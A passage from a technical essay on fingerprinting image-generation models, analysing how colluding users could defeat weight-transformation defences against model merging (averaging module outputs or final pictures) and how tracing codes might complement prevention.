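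The same problem affects the method in *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which trains a correction to the base model that works at full strength but fails when somebody scales it up or down. Averaging two unrelated corrections halves both and triggers the failure. But if Alice and Bob have the same correction, their average contains it at full strength. Jang and colleagues also point out that function-preserving transformations require the distributor to control the full weights. When they applied the secret matrices to low-rank corrections released without the base model, the accuracy of a single unmerged model fell from 88 percent to about 6 percent or less.

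### Combining whole modules or their outputs

Colluders might avoid matching channels by taking the whole marked module from one copy. In Fei's scheme this works but doesn't help them, because the copies differ only in that module. A model with Alice's module is identical to Alice's copy, so its pictures carry her fingerprint.

If the distributor spread a longer fingerprint over several modules, colluders could build a working model from modules of different copies. Each module gives the right output whatever shuffle it contains, so Alice's first module would work with Bob's second. This would let them choose whose part of the fingerprint to use in each module. Fingerprinting codes are designed to resist this position-by-position mixing.

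They can also keep both modules and average what comes out. If Alice's and Bob's modules receive the same input, the average of their outputs is

$$W_2\left(\frac{\gamma_A+\gamma_B}{2}\odot W_1x+\frac{\beta_A+\beta_B}{2}\right).$$

The transformations disappear because neither affects its module's output. The result is exactly the undefended average, the model with an FID score of 23.55. The colluders do not have to recover any secret, and the only extra work is running a second small module.

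The colluders can avoid even that overhead. Because the module has no nonlinear step, such as one that replaces negative numbers, they can multiply it out into one table $W_2\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,W_1$ and one list $W_2\beta$, then average these across their copies. In the toy network, this means noticing that every copy multiplies by 8. A distributor could block this shortcut by adding a nonlinear step between the layers, but would then have to give up sign flips, and the colluders could still run the modules side by side.

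Colluders can also combine the final pictures, much as coalitions can answer from several language models. Fei's copies share everything before the decoder, so colluders can remove the noise, which is the slow step, only once, then run each decoder on the result and average the pictures pixel by pixel. No function-preserving transformation can prevent this. Averaging should be harder with DistriMark, which puts each user's mark in the starting noise, because different noise leads to a different picture. Neither scheme's collusion tests include any of these attacks.

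### Prevention together with tracing

Fei and colleagues prefer prevention to tracing for two reasons. Current generators can carry only short fingerprints, probably too short for a tracing code. Tracing also can't begin until a pirate model exists and somebody has found its output. If the merged model produces useless pictures, tracing is unnecessary, however many people collude. The marked module, including the transformation, adds at most 1.5 percent to the time needed to generate a picture.

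These are good reasons to use the transformation against people who download a merging tool and average whatever they have. They are weaker against colluders who know how the transformation works, because they can keep trying in private until the pictures look right, feedback that colluders who want to remove marks don't get.

If colluders defeat the transformation by realigning their copies before averaging them, the fingerprint in the average is as weak as it would be without the defense. A tracing code could still work on that average, because the bits that the colluders' copies share survive.

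The transformation does not interfere with fingerprinting, because it changes neither the pictures nor the fingerprint in a single copy. Fei and colleagues propose testing fingerprinting codes in future work, though this would first require longer fingerprints. The code should also not depend on colluders averaging their weights, since a defence against averaging gives them a reason to choose another attack.
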